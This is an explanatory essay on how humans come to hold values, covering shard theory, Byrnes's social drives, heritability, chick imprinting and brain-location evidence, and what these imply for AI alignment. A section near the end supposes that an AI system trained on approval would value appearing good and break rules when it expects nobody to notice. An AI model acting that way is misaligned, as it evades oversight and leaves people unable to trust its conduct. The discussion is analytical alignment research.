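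CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, uses the example of someone whose friend smiles. For a small girl who has just met a classmate called Maya, the process might go like this:

1. The girl tells a joke and Maya smiles. The sight of the smile sets off an innate reward. The circuit responds to a pattern on a face and contains no information about Maya or about friendship.
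2. The girl's brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to sit next to Maya and thinking of the joke. Researchers call this credit assignment.
3. The next time Maya is nearby, the same thoughts come more easily. The girl now has the beginnings of a friendship shard. It has no effect at bath time, when nothing reminds her of Maya.
4. Meanwhile, she is learning to predict what happens around her. She finds out that Maya loves dogs and cries when others leave her out. The shard can now affect her plans, so if she thinks of inviting Maya to see a puppy, she is more likely to do it.
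5. Other shards form in the same way. When there is one biscuit left, a shard for sweet things makes her more likely to eat it, and the friendship shard makes her more likely to give it to Maya.

The second step does most of the work. A simplified version of the rule would be:

new strength of a thought = old strength + learning rate × reward × how active the thought was

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and every smile brings a reward of 1. The girl's plan to sit with Maya is fully active before each of 20 smiles, so its strength rises by 20 × 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 2. The thought of a toy truck is half active before four of the smiles, so its strength rises by 4 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. She ends up drawn ten times as strongly to Maya as to the truck, although her genes contain nothing about either.

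The rule strengthens the girl's thoughts about Maya rather than thoughts about reward. Turner and Pope use this to explain why people usually care about their friends and not about the signals in their own brains. If someone offered the girl a pill that triggered the same reward as Maya's smile, her friendship shard would not make her want it, because she was never thinking about pills when Maya smiled.

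Shards in a large neural network could be sophisticated enough to behave as if they were negotiating with one another, according to *Shard Theory*, an introduction on LessWrong, where Turner and Pope published their essays. This might explain why people act against their better judgement. In the morning, the girl may sincerely plan to share her biscuits because she is thinking about Maya. By the afternoon she can smell them, and the shard for sweet things has much more influence.

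In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning. Its emphasis on context fits conditioning well, but the theory leaves out "top-down" influences, which may make values less tied to particular contexts. For example, if the girl hears that Maya has been lying about her, her feelings about Maya may change at once in the classroom, at the park and at home, even though she has had no new experiences with Maya in any of those places.

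Wanting Maya's company is also different from caring how Maya is. From the 20 smiles, the girl could equally well learn to value Maya's happiness, Maya's face or being funny. Which of these she comes to value depends on what she was thinking about before the smiles. If she was often working out how to cheer Maya up, she may come to value Maya's being cheerful. If she was mostly thinking about her jokes, she may come to value being funny and having an audience. So shard theory allows simple rewards to produce real concern for others, but it doesn't explain why they so often do.

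### Why a learned value might fade

Byrnes agrees with much of this. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes 2025) defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and so now seems good as an end in itself. This is close to a shard. But Byrnes adds that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, because people never stop learning.

Suppose the girl starts slipping stickers into Maya's bag in secret, so she never sees Maya find them. If her reward comes only from smiles she can see, she gets no reward from these presents. Under the reinforcement learning rule for updating forecasts, with α = 0.1, each one removes a tenth of the value she still attaches to giving them. A value of 10 falls to about 3.5 after ten presents and about 1.2 after twenty. But many people keep doing secret favours for years.

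Byrnes makes the same argument about spiders. Genes can build a crude detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone has good reason to think is behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people could solve the problem by closing their eyes, and would soon learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about. Byrnes concludes that the brain's reward system must itself learn to respond to the thought of a spider. People would then get real rewards and punishments just from thinking. His example is someone who realises an hour after a confusing conversation that the other person was complimenting them, and feels pleased at that moment.

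A defender of shard theory could answer that the girl's secret presents are a small part of a friendship full of visible smiles, so the shard as a whole keeps getting stronger. This is plausible for friends who see each other every day, but less convincing for people who give money to strangers abroad or carry out a dead parent's wishes, since a learner with enough experience should be able to tell those situations apart from the ones that end in a smile. Byrnes's argument shows that whatever reward sustains the value has to respond to thoughts as well as to sights and sounds, but it does not show that the reward must be specifically social.

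### Byrnes's social drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, consists of learning algorithms that start with random settings. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify in detail. Some of these circuits are innate drives, which produce rewards for things like eating when hungry and punishments for things like pain. In the 2026 version, he traces compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice to innate reactions in the Steering Subsystem.

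The steering part has no representation of saxophones or school reports, but it does have signals for arousal, pain, pleasure and other bodily states. Byrnes therefore thinks that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, and not to what they see or believe. He proposes a "compassion / spite circuit", which depends on three things. One is whether the brain currently treats the other person as a friend or an enemy. Another is arousal, which rises for a moment when an encounter matters. The third is whether the other person seems to be feeling good or bad. As a rough formula:

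reward = friendliness × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

Let friendliness run from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, arousal from 0 to 1, and the other person's apparent feelings from −1 to 1. When Maya falls over and cries, the girl might get 0.8 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.4, which is unpleasant and gives her a motive to help. If a boy she hates falls over, she might get −0.8 × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.4 and enjoy it.

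The circuit has different effects depending on whether the other person is thinking about the learner at the time. Byrnes gives each combination a name:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: the learner wants them to be happy | Approval: the learner wants them to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: the learner wants them to suffer | Provocation: the learner wants to pick a fight |

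The wish for approval can come from a drive that rewards the learner when a friend is pleased, without a separate circuit. People react most strongly to someone who has just made eye contact with them or called their name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about them. The drive will therefore mostly reward the learner when a friend is pleased with the learner.

In Byrnes's theory, one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, yet some people have much more of one than the other. He explains this with an imaginary woman called Phoebe, who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. Her circuit is active mainly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to seek approval more than to relieve suffering. This explanation could be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a suitable history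 of reactions could explain almost any mixture of compassion and approval-seeking.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses the approval drive to explain why people follow norms. The drive is innate, but it doesn't favour any particular norm. Depending on whom someone admires, it can make them honest or ruthless, tidy or scruffy. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The drive also affects which desires people regard as truly their own. If someone enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone, and her friends admire walkers, she will tend to regard the desire to walk as truly her own and reading as a bad habit. If her friends admire readers, she will tend to see it the other way round.

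Pride comes from the same drive. Since the reward system responds to thoughts, people can get a weak dose of approval by imagining how they would look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that some people do this ten thousand times a day. This would explain why people often behave well when nobody is watching. Someone certain that nobody will find out may still feel bad about breaking a rule, much as someone sitting on a sealed box may still feel nervous about the spider inside. Byrnes does not think the effect is completely reliable and expects people to break rules more often when they are confident of getting away with it.

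One of Byrnes's readers objected that a wish for approval could keep the punishment of rule-breakers going but couldn't start it. If nobody yet punishes dishonesty, punishing a liar won't show anyone that you value honesty. Byrnes answered that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, as when a girl who wants pizza is annoyed with her sister for demanding sushi, and everyone then learns that anger at someone is a sign of disliking what they did. Someone who wants to impress an admirer of honesty can then do so by getting angry at a liar.

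Sympathy also has less admirable effects. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and the easiest way to stop is to think about something else. People can also come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person. Byrnes thinks approval is part of why people don't always look away, since they like to imagine that others see them as compassionate. So an innate reward for other people's happiness does not by itself produce concern for everyone.

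### How much evidence there is for specific drives

Byrnes is confident about the division of the brain into two parts but calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has yet found the groups of neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He also revises his views often. In June 2026, for example, he added a note to an older post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading and referring readers to his later work.

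Some of the evidence comes from a 2014 experiment that Byrnes mentions, in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they were on friendly terms with. This looks like sympathy, though Byrnes admits that it could have a simpler cause, such as an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak, which is the kind of reward that shard theory relies on.

He also appeals to sociopathy, which he attributes mainly to unusually low arousal. If arousal in the formula falls from 0.5 to 0.05, Maya's crying produces a punishment of 0.04 instead of 0.4. Hunger and other drives don't depend on arousal in this way, so a sociopath could enjoy food as much as anyone while feeling little sympathy and little need for approval. His account fits the common picture of sociopaths, but so does shard theory, in which a child who found smiles unrewarding would not form a friendship shard.

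Guilt is harder to explain. Byrnes says that blame from friends feels very bad, and guilt might be what people feel when they imagine that blame and also sympathize with whoever they hurt. But another reader of his said she felt almost no guilt or concern for others, though she was extremely sensitive to their opinions. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, and stressed that he was only guessing.

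A case like hers would be easier to explain if guilt had a separate innate basis. Sznycer (2019) treats pride, shame and guilt as separate adaptations, each for a different problem. Pride leads people to advertise achievements that make others value them more. Shame leads people to limit the damage when others might learn something discreditable about them. Guilt leads people to make amends when they have given too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters to them.

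In a university news story by Estrada, Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward", which makes his view of pride similar to Byrnes's. His colleague Leda Cosmides adds there that people "can't just stumble about, discovering after the fact what brings approval." She means that acting first and learning from the reaction can have bad consequences, so people need some way to predict which acts others will value. Shard theory can explain how they do this, since a child's world model includes predictions about other people. But the child would still have to care about those predictions before acting.

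### Feelings that evaluate, and values that spread quickly

Children acquire many values without being rewarded. A child who has never eaten an insect may find the idea revolting, while a child from another culture may look forward to eating them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* describes one way a group can pass on its norms. Approval works as a reward and disapproval as a punishment, so people repeat what others like. But a child can only learn this way after she has done something, and she would need a separate lesson for each kind of act.

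Carruthers thinks evolution has given people faster ways to acquire values. Besides biases about whom and what to copy, he proposes innate mechanisms of emotional learning that let people quickly acquire their culture's values. On this view, genes specify a way of learning values from other people, rather than particular values such as disgust at insects or respect for elders. Carruthers sums up human nature as "culture-enabling nature".

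He also points out that people's expectations strongly affect what they feel. Placebos, for example, can greatly reduce pain. This is odd if feelings evolved to tell animals what is good for them, just as eyes would be of little use if they saw whatever their owner expected. But it makes sense if feelings have to be open to influence from other people. A child whose aunt recoils from a mushroom can come to feel disgusted by it without being poisoned first. However, she will also absorb her group's mistakes as easily as its wisdom.

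Carruthers's work on feeling also bears on whether a learner of values must start with a value concept. Pains, pleasures, emotions and desires all have valence, meaning that they are pleasant or unpleasant. In *Valence and Value*, Carruthers (2018) argues that valence is a nonconceptual representation of value. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* explains the general idea with the example of Abe, who has a backache. On this type of theory, his pain is unpleasant because it represents the condition of his back as bad.

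"Nonconceptual" means that Abe can be in this state without having the concept BAD, just as someone can see an exact shade of green without having a concept for it. A baby who spits out something bitter represents it as bad in this sense. The representation guides what she does, but she can't yet reason with it, so she can't use it to think that the food is not bad, or that it would be bad to give it to her brother.

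Other philosophers think that valence is more like a command, such as "less of this!" Carruthers, in *On Valence*, compares the two theories and argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the animal. If the command theory is right instead, an unpleasant feeling would move the baby to spit without representing anything as bad. Either way, she can start to prefer some things to others before she has any value concepts.

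This also gives a child something to learn BAD from. BAD fails the perceptual test because hitting, lying and breaking a promise don't look alike. But if she has come to feel uneasy about all three, she could detect that shared feeling and form a concept for whatever causes it. This would not be quite the adult concept, because many unpleasant things, such as injections, are not morally bad, and people can enjoy doing wrong. She would still have to learn to separate what is bad from what feels bad, perhaps by hearing adults say things like "I know it hurts, but it's good for you."

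### Miller's objection from heritability

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that shard theory treats the mind as nearly a blank slate. If everyone starts with the same few crude rewards and learns their values from experience, he argued, differences in people's values should come mainly from upbringing. But twin studies suggest that they don't.

Identical twins share practically all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the two kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, researchers can estimate the effects of genes and of a shared home from how strongly the twins' scores on some trait correlate:

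heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

effect of a shared home = 2 × correlation for fraternal twins − correlation for identical twins

Suppose the political views of identical twins correlate at 0.40 and those of fraternal twins at 0.20. The heritability is then 0.40, meaning that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population, and the effect of a shared home is 0. Miller cites findings that political values are about 40% heritable, and a review of studies covering over 14 million pairs of twins that found an average heritability of 49% across thousands of traits. For most of those traits, a shared home had little effect. Heritability can also rise with age, as it did for helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven in one study. Miller thinks shard theory implies that heritability should fall with age, because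 experience accumulates.

Turner replied that a trait can be heritable even if the genes don't specify its content. Mathematical ability is heritable, but presumably nobody has genes for algebra. Genes might affect how fast some region of the brain learns or how its neurons are initially connected, and so make algebra easier for some people. In the same way, genes could influence someone's politics without containing anything about political parties.

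This is a good reply because heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people, not how much they contribute to building a trait. Genes build arms, but most people with only one arm lost the other in an accident, so the number of arms a person has is barely heritable. We therefore can't use twin studies to determine whether compassion comes from a specific innate drive or from a simple reward for seeing smiles. If people differ genetically in how rewarding they find smiles, compassion will be heritable even when it comes from the simple reward.

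The small effect of a shared home is a more serious problem for shard theory. If values come from particular rewarded experiences, children who grow up in the same home should resemble one another because they share many of those experiences. Shard theorists could borrow an explanation from Byrnes, who thinks that people try many ways of acting throughout their lives and keep the ones that feel good to them. An introvert will go to some parties and then stop, whatever her parents encouraged. Over time, people's habits would match their innate drives more closely, so heritability would rise with age. Experience would still shape their values, but their genes would influence which experiences they sought and which they enjoyed.

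To borrow this explanation, shard theorists have to accept that innate rewards differ from person to person and matter a great deal, but not that any of them are specifically social. Twin studies also provide little evidence about what culture contributes, because the twins in a study usually grow up in the same country at the same time.

### An AI system trained only on approval

Children learn values partly from other people's approval, and companies train AI systems partly on human ratings. Defenders of shard theory find this similarity somewhat encouraging. Anyone who claims that learning from approval can't produce good values has to explain why it so often does in children. Byrnes attributes this to children's innate drives, which an AI system would lack unless its designers built them in.

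| | Shard theory | Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts at the start | No value concepts; the learner builds a world model by predicting what it will observe | No value concepts, but innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact |
| Innate rewards | A few simple ones tied to the senses, such as sweet tastes and smiles | Dozens, including rewards for the apparent happiness and approval of friends |
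| Upbringing | Rewarded experiences that determine which shards form | Friends and idols to please, and the norms they hold |
| An AI system trained only on human approval | It comes to value whatever it was representing just before people approved, which could be their welfare or something else | It comes to value being seen to behave well, and will break rules when it expects nobody to notice |

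Byrnes considers a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows the rules. He thinks it would learn to want its owner to notice it following them, rather than to take pride in following them, because its rewards depended on being noticed. If it broke a rule unnoticed, it would lose nothing. A child's reward system also responds when she imagines what her parents would think, so she can feel ashamed of something nobody saw. Byrnes makes this prediction for systems that learn mainly by trial and error. Language models differ because they first learn to imitate people, who have this kind of reward system.

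According to shard theory, the robot's values depend on its thoughts as well as on its owner's behaviour. It may come to value following the rule if it was representing the rule before each reward, or its owner's attention if it was representing that. The designers would therefore need to know what the robot was representing during training, which they could not learn from approval alone.

Byrnes is considering whether designers should try to copy the human drives. They might set the friend–enemy signal permanently to "friend", so that the system never enjoyed anyone's suffering. But he worries that a system without spite might misread spite in people, because the circuit he proposes infers what others feel from what the learner has felt. The approval drive also has drawbacks. Byrnes blames it for flattery, sugar-coating and lying, and for the tendency of powerful people to surround themselves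 with flunkies.

The two predictions also depend on whether the system keeps learning. Byrnes's argument that unrewarded desires fade is about brains, which keep learning for life. If a system came to value people's welfare early in training and its designers then stopped training it, it could keep that value without further reward. If it kept learning from approval after release, it would have many chances to discover which good deeds people never notice.

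## Whether genes can target a concept with no fixed appearance

Nobody can recognise a death, a promise or a swindle by appearance alone. Nativists infer from facts like this that such concepts are probably innate, at least in part. Alex Turner instead infers from such facts that genes cannot detect when someone is thinking about one of these things, so they cannot directly reward or punish the thought.

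Each inference needs a further premise. Nativists add that experience could not supply a concept that fails both the perceptual test and the definability test. Turner adds that people do learn these concepts, and that a learned concept has no predictable place in the brain. These premises conflict, because the nativists' premise is false if people learn DEATH from ordinary experience. If DEATH is innate, Turner's argument does not apply to it, since genes may have built it in a known place and connected it to fear. Turner's argument therefore cannot prove that people learn a concept, because that is one of its premises.

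Genes could target even a learned concept if the specialised learning systems that Laurence and Margolis propose store their results in the same part of everyone's brain.

### The face detector and the thought of death

Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares genes to engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The engineers could write a goal that counts the trees in the system's world model, but before training there is no world model, and they cannot predict which circuits will represent trees. Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. The cortex probably starts out with random connections, so where the concept DEATH forms depends on learning, and genes cannot specify its location in advance.

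Genes fix the positions of the nerve fibres that carry signals from the eye, so they could build a circuit that takes input from those fibres and releases a reward in response to the proportions of a cute face. No fibres with genetically fixed positions carry the thought of death. A doctor's letter, a song or an empty chair can each bring it to mind, and the signals they produce in the eye or ear have nothing in common.

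Turner's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He accepts that genes help shape the whole brain, but denies that they can specify a circuit that fires only when someone thinks about death. He says the same about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner, being scammed, one's family and other people's higher status. Since people have strong feelings about all of these, he concludes that the feelings come from simpler innate machinery combined with learning, as in shard theory.

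The size of the genome is another reason to expect simple machinery. One guess, from a reply to Geoffrey Miller in the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, is that describing people's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. People have about 25,000 genes and about 100 trillion connections between neurons. These numbers rule out a genetic list of everything people value, but genes could still target a few dozen important concepts.

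Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

1. Genes have solved the problem of finding learned concepts, and designers of AI systems could solve it too.
2. Genes have solved it in a way that designers cannot copy.
3. Genes cannot directly detect the great majority of interesting thoughts.

Turner favours the third possibility and thinks it would be enormously important for alignment. If it is true, people come to care about one another even though their genes cannot target the concept of another person, and AI designers might be able to copy whatever produces that care. But genes might be able to target some concepts and not others, and one of Turner's readers thought that the first and third possibilities were both partly true.

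One objection to Turner's argument is that learning is less random than he assumes. Everyone's visual system seems to learn edges first and shapes later, and perhaps the concept PERSON always forms at about the same position relative to these, so genes could connect a reward to that position. Turner replies that people born blind develop dramatically different functional brain areas, so in their brains the circuit would be connected to something other than PERSON. Yet they still care about others, so he concludes that the circuit either does not exist or contributes little to caring.

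Turner admitted that evolution might have found some other way to detect thoughts about people, but he put the probability below 4%. After talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave a probability of about 8% to a broader claim, that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He lowered this to 3% in August 2022, after reading about the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of the ethologist Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s. Lorenz had called pecking in chicks innate, and Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%. Researchers had developed gradient routing, a method of training neural networks in which chosen data change only chosen parts of the network. If brains do something similar, genes could determine roughly where some kinds of concept form.

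The fall to 3% is hard to justify, because Lehrman's criticism is about how a behaviour develops, not whether genes can locate a concept. The rise to 30% makes more sense, because gradient routing bears directly on the premise that learned concepts have no predictable location.

### A crude detector that finds a better one

Genes might not need to specify where in the brain a learned concept is stored. One of Turner's readers suggested that genes could store a few rough examples of trees and, once the brain has developed, connect the reward to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. The examples would not have to define a tree, because they would only have to pick out the right neuron from those that learning had produced.

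Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposes a more detailed mechanism, which he calls proxy matching. For a newly hatched chick it would go like this:

1. An older part of the brain contains an innate detector that responds to something like a large, nearby, moving thing.
2. A newer part of the brain learns from what the chick sees, and forms separate circuits for its mother, the straw and the wall.
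3. For a short time after hatching, the brain links the innate detector to whichever learned circuit is most often active at the same moments.
4. The learned circuit takes over, and the chick now follows its own mother and ignores other large moving things.

Suppose the detector fires at 300 of the chick's first 1,000 waking moments. The circuit for the mother is active at 280 moments, and 270 of these are among the detector's 300. The circuit for straw is active at 600 moments, and 180 of these are among the 300, the number expected by chance. The detector's correlation with the mother circuit is 0.90 and its correlation with the straw circuit is 0, so the brain can pick out the mother circuit even though the detector makes mistakes.

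Cannell thinks that correlation alone may be too weak when the detector makes many mistakes, and that the learned circuit should also accept only things that closely resemble what the animal met during the early period. A chick would then reject a passing dog it had never seen, even though the crude detector would have accepted it.

Imprinting fits this account quite well. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes it as a process in which a young bird becomes attached to an object, typically a parent, just by being near it during a sensitive period around hatching. In principle the object can be of any kind, but *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists innate preferences that steer chicks towards suitable objects, including preferences for red, things that start moving by themselves and face-like patterns.

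Experiments on chicks with no visual experience show that the innate part is crude. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in the dark preferred to approach animated points of light that moved like a living animal, but a cat's movements attracted them as well as a hen's. Chicks are more particular about shape. According to *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, they prefer a stuffed jungle fowl to a box covered with scrambled pieces of one, and the arrangement of the head and neck seems to matter most. A detector that also responds to cats is good enough for a chick that hatches under a hen, but it fails in unusual surroundings. Cannell mentions birds that imprint on a human or a glider.

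Turner replies that all these examples depend on things the animal can see, and he never doubted that genes can build detectors for those. He asks what the crude detector could be for a concept like being cheated. He considered a detector for the bodily signs of anger and found it implausible. A boy who swaps his sandwich for a biscuit that never comes gets angry, but he would also be angry if a dog ate the sandwich, so a detector for anger would not distinguish CHEATED from ROBBED BY A DOG.

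Cannell answers that several crude detectors could work in sequence. For jealousy, attraction first makes someone pay close attention to a particular person. Detectors for smiles, eye contact, laughter and touch then respond when that person shows interest in somebody else, and the brain links jealousy to the learned concept that is active at those moments. He adds that people get angry at inanimate objects but are less prone to feel jealous of them, as expected if jealousy depends on human cues. This is ingenious, but Cannell is explaining facts that were already well known, and he does not identify the circuits involved.

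Imprinting shows that genes can target something whose appearance they do not encode, because the chick learns the details of its mother's looks from experience. Chicks can also imprint on some abstract features. McCabe reports that they can recognise whether the parts of the object they imprinted on were alike or different, a relation that no single colour or shape shows. But every chick's mother has an appearance. Proxy matching could target a concept without one only if some detectable cue accompanied the concept often enough in childhood and rarely accompanied anything else.

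Researchers may be able to test Cannell's idea by studying the brain region involved in imprinting. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews strong evidence that chicks store the memory in a part of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium. Processes in the same region are closely tied to a predisposition that develops without specific experience. If Cannell is right, researchers should be able to find where an innate preference and a learned memory become linked, and to prevent the link from forming.

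### Using the body's own signals

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thinks the problem hardly arises and that Turner's essay confused many people. Animals avoided danger, looked for food and found mates long before any of them had a cortex, using older control systems that work with chemical and nervous signals about the state of the body. When evolution added the cortex, it supplied these signals to the cortex as another sense, called interoception, and the cortex learned to predict them along with sights and sounds. Evolution therefore did not have to search a new world model for FOOD or DANGER.

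Suppose a dog lunges at a man from behind a gate. Innate circuits make his heart race. His cortex learns that a lunging dog comes before this state, then that growling does, and then that the gate does. Eventually the thought of walking past the gate sets off part of the reaction, and he takes another route. His genes specify the bodily state and make him try to avoid it, but they contain nothing about gates. He learns from experience what predicts that state. Kulveit's own example is that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon produces bodily fear.

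Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but he asked whether we know it to be true. He expected that some of it happens, but wanted evidence that genes access abstract concepts in this way. He also could not see how bodily signals would make it easier to explain why people love their families.

More recent neuroscience supports Kulveit's starting point. In *Cortical and subcortical mapping of the human allostatic–interoceptive system*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a powerful brain scanner to map the system the brain uses to model the body's state and prepare for its needs. This system includes both the cortex and older regions beneath it. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the mammalian brain grew by elaborating older circuits and adding new ones, and that the cortex still influences behaviour through older motor centres. Both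 works make it likely that learned concepts have some connection to old bodily circuits, but neither shows that genes can determine which concepts get connected.

On Kulveit's account, genes target a state of the body, and experience determines which concepts come to predict it. This works well for DANGER, because dangers look different from one another but tend to have similar effects on the body. DEATH is harder to explain, since nobody learns about their own death by going through it. On this account, the fear would have to come from things connected with death, such as pain or suffocation. But the fear might need no special explanation. One participant in the debate said he would hate to have his arm turned into a balloon animal, even though evolution never prepared him for it, because he can see that the results would be bad. People may likewise fear death because it would prevent nearly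 everything else they want.

Part of this dispute is over what "directly" means. Ngo pointed out that people might disagree about whether a given method is roundabout or specifies something directly. Another reader proposed a test that avoids the word. If a gene could change how its carriers think about seeking power and had no other noticeable effect, genes would have precise control over that concept, whatever the mechanism.

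### Evidence from blind people and face-deprived monkeys

Turner's argument depends on learned concepts having no predictable place in the brain, which neuroscientists can investigate. Laurence and Margolis collect much of the relevant evidence in their "argument from neural wiring". They argue that experience changes the brain only within narrow limits, and that innate specialisation best explains those limits.

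Their opponents often cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed groups of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and the ferrets could use it to approach things they could only see. This seems to show that input determines what a piece of cortex does. Laurence and Margolis reply that the change was fairly shallow. The auditory cortex did not develop the further areas that normally work out an object's shape, speed and location, and its overall wiring stayed much the same.

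In another experiment, researchers bred mice whose neurons could not release the chemicals that carry signals between them. The mice died at birth, but until then their brains looked much like those of normal mice, with the same layers in the cortex. So genes can lay out much of a brain without experience. This result does not refute Turner, because a cortex with a fixed layout could still start with random connection strengths.

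Studies of blind people bear more directly on his argument. When sighted people think about artefacts, parts of the visual system nearer the middle of the brain respond, and when they think about animals, parts further out respond. The usual explanation was that animals and artefacts look different. In 2009 Bradford Mahon and colleagues scanned the brains of people blind from birth while they listened to the names of animals and artefacts and judged the sizes of the things named. The scans showed the same arrangement as in sighted people. In the same year, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that early-blind people use the same brain areas as sighted people to think about other people's mental states, although they cannot see faces, gestures or where anyone is looking.

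Location works in a similar way. Laurent Renier and colleagues played pairs of piano chords to people blind from an early age, who judged either whether the two sounds came from the same place or whether they were the same chord. Judging place produced more activity than judging the chord in a part of the visual cortex that sighted people use to locate what they see. This area was also more active when the blind participants judged which finger had been touched than when they judged the type of touch.

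The evidence on faces is more complicated. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes an experiment in which researchers raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room. Scans then showed areas specialised for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, but none for faces. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

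An animal with no face areas may still have some ability to recognise faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* reports that monkeys deprived of faces could still tell them apart, and that a neural network trained without faces still developed a weaker form of the specialisation for faces. General experience with objects may provide part of what face recognition needs.

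Even normal monkeys are not born with fully developed face areas. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers repeatedly scanned four infants that had seen plenty of faces, and the areas emerged over the first year. Human babies may develop them sooner. *Face detection mechanisms* describes recordings of electrical brain activity in babies one to four days old. Their response to face-like patterns seemed to come partly from the cortex, though this method locates activity only roughly.

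Blind people can develop a response to faces in the same brain area as sighted people, without ever seeing a face. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, trained early-blind people to use a device that turns images into sound. After the participants learned to distinguish simple faces from houses and other shapes, faces produced more activity in the left fusiform face area. Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022), in *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, found a similar response in people blind from birth, and it varied with whether the face was upright.

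These findings are compatible with the monkey experiment. The blind participants had learned about faces through sound, and had presumably touched some, while the monkeys had little experience of faces to learn from. A face area seems to need experience of faces through some sense, but its location seems largely predictable. Turner thought genes could not rely on a learned concept having a predictable location.

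His argument from blindness is therefore much weaker than he believed. The brain areas for animals, locations and other people's thoughts are in roughly the same places in blind and sighted people, so a circuit connected to the usual area for thinking about people might work in a blind person too. Blind people's brains do differ in other ways. For example, their visual cortex helps them read Braille, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses makes reading harder.

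This is still far from a detector for DEATH. Each point in a typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. If genes connected a reward to the whole area for thinking about other minds, they could make people interested in what others think. But they could not use it to reward a thought about a friend's happiness and punish a thought about her misery unless those thoughts also had predictable places within the area.

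A shared location does not prove that genes are targeting anything, either. Laurence and Margolis note that literate people recognise written words with the same small brain region, to within a few millimetres. Writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared a place for it. They suggest that the region already had a suitable structure and connections, which is a broadly nativist explanation. On this explanation, people can still learn something in a predictable part of the brain without genes having attached any feeling to it.

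A boy called Adam suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16, he answered questions about living things no better than chance, whether or not they concerned appearance, but did about as well as other people on questions about non-living things. The rest of his brain apparently could not take over, which suggests that people depend on particular tissue to learn about living things. However, this is only one case, and his surviving tissue may not have been entirely healthy.

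Autism comes closest to the proposed test of a gene that affects one concept. In a 1985 false-belief test, most of the autistic children said that a doll would look for her marble where it really was, whereas children with Down's syndrome usually answered correctly. Alan Leslie and Laila Thaiss later found that autistic children who failed this task could say what an out-of-date photograph would show, which other children found harder than the question about belief. So their difficulty seems to be with the concept BELIEF, not with representation in general. But many genes contribute to autism, and it affects much besides this task. The finding is also about people's ability to use a concept, while Turner asks whether genes can make people care about what it represents.

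### Building in a concept when nobody knows how it will look

Engineers can study a simpler version of the question, in which they know exactly what they built in. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) begins with a beaver that people had raised since infancy. It built a "dam" in their house out of household items, although it had never seen a dam and had no branches or mud. Pickett and colleagues ask how designers could give a machine a similar drive, such as picking up litter, without knowing what its sensors will be like. Training makes this harder because networks that start from different random settings end up with different internal representations.

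Their experiment reduces the problem to spotting a word. A network receives text from Wikipedia one letter at a time, with each letter shown as a random handwritten example. The pixels of every image are rearranged in the same way so that the network cannot rely on shape. The network has no labels showing which images are of the same letter, but it must react whenever the letters f, n, o, r and d appear in sequence. The researchers also tried a version with photographs, in which apples stand for a, beds for f and buses for n.

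The designers build in a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, h follows t about 14% of the time. The table doesn't describe what any letter looks like, but it can be enough to identify the letters. Imagine a language with two letters in which A is always followed by B, while B is followed by either letter equally often. If a learner sees that a circle is always followed by a square, while a square can be followed by either shape, the circle must be A.

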